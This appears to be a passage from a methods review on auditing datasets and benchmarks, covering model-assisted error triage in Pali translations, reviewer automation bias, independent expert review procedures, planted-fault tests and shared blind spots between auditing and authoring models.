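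The reviewer's corrections explain only part of the improvement. Correcting 20% of the items could raise accuracy from 57.5% to at most 77.5%, so the rest must come from Gemma's own replacements, which the researchers accepted for items the reviewer had not reached. The method can also introduce errors, as it did in up to 5% of the items in a third dataset whose formulas were already correct. It works only if the model rarely rejects correct formulas, and Brunello and colleagues advise testing for this on a small sample of any new dataset.

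An audit that catches most errors can also raise many false alarms. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three strong models look for errors in translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism, using an existing English translation as a guide. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of these translations and found errors in 190. The models caught 185 of the 190 (97%) but also flagged 102 translations that Metzger considered valid. The 500 were chosen to include many doubtful cases, so the error rate on ordinary translations would be lower.

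New texts would have no English translation to use as a guide, so Metzger also had the three models score 3,000 translations using only the Pali source. If experts reviewed the 300 with the lowest scores, they would find 169 of the 207 major errors, but the next 300 would add only 27. After that, experts might learn more from a random sample of the rest. These figures are probably too favorable, because the same three models also decided which errors counted as major.

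### How expert review fails

Reviewers may accept a model's suggestions too readily. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled subjective material. Suggestions from a model did not make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model's F1 score (from 0 to 1) was up to 0.56 higher on some categories when measured against these labels than against labels made without suggestions.

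*Bias in the Loop* (2025) used a more objective task and found that people had only a weak tendency to leave errors in suggested labels uncorrected. People with negative attitudes towards AI changed more labels, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. Neither experiment tested experts editing long, fluent answers, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in that setting.

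Reviewers can guard against this by reaching their own judgment first. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers studied the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used a stricter procedure, in which two groups of people reviewed 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures, and neither group ever saw the other's labels or the models'. The stricter procedure protects reviewers' independence, but they can't save time by starting from a good draft.

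Some experts also use chatbots for work that data firms sell as human. The accounts Dzieza collected show that this happens but not how often. If a reviewer simply asks a chatbot whether an item is sound, the review adds little to an automated audit, and their agreement makes both look more reliable than they are.

One way to test reviewers is to mix in items with planted faults, including some that chatbots tend to miss. The share they catch also affects how many faulty items could remain when a sample appears clean. If reviewers notice only half of all faults, finding none in 60 items is compatible with almost 10% of items being faulty, instead of 5% if they notice every fault.

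An auditing model may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the items. Metzger compared the strong judges with judges from the same class as the translators, none of which scored its own work. Among the 500 translations with human labels, the lowest-scoring fifth contained 74% of the major errors when the strong judges scored them and 56% when the other judges did. The other judges were both less capable and more similar to the translators, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Neither Metzger nor Tu and colleagues ran a direct test, which would compare equally capable judges from the writer's model family and from other families.

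Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write items get used to their own solutions and forget that their choices are not obvious to others, which may be why the experts did not flag the two dropped samples in BIXBench. The best person to check an unflagged item is therefore an expert who did not write it and who attempts it before seeing the reference answer or any model's verdict.
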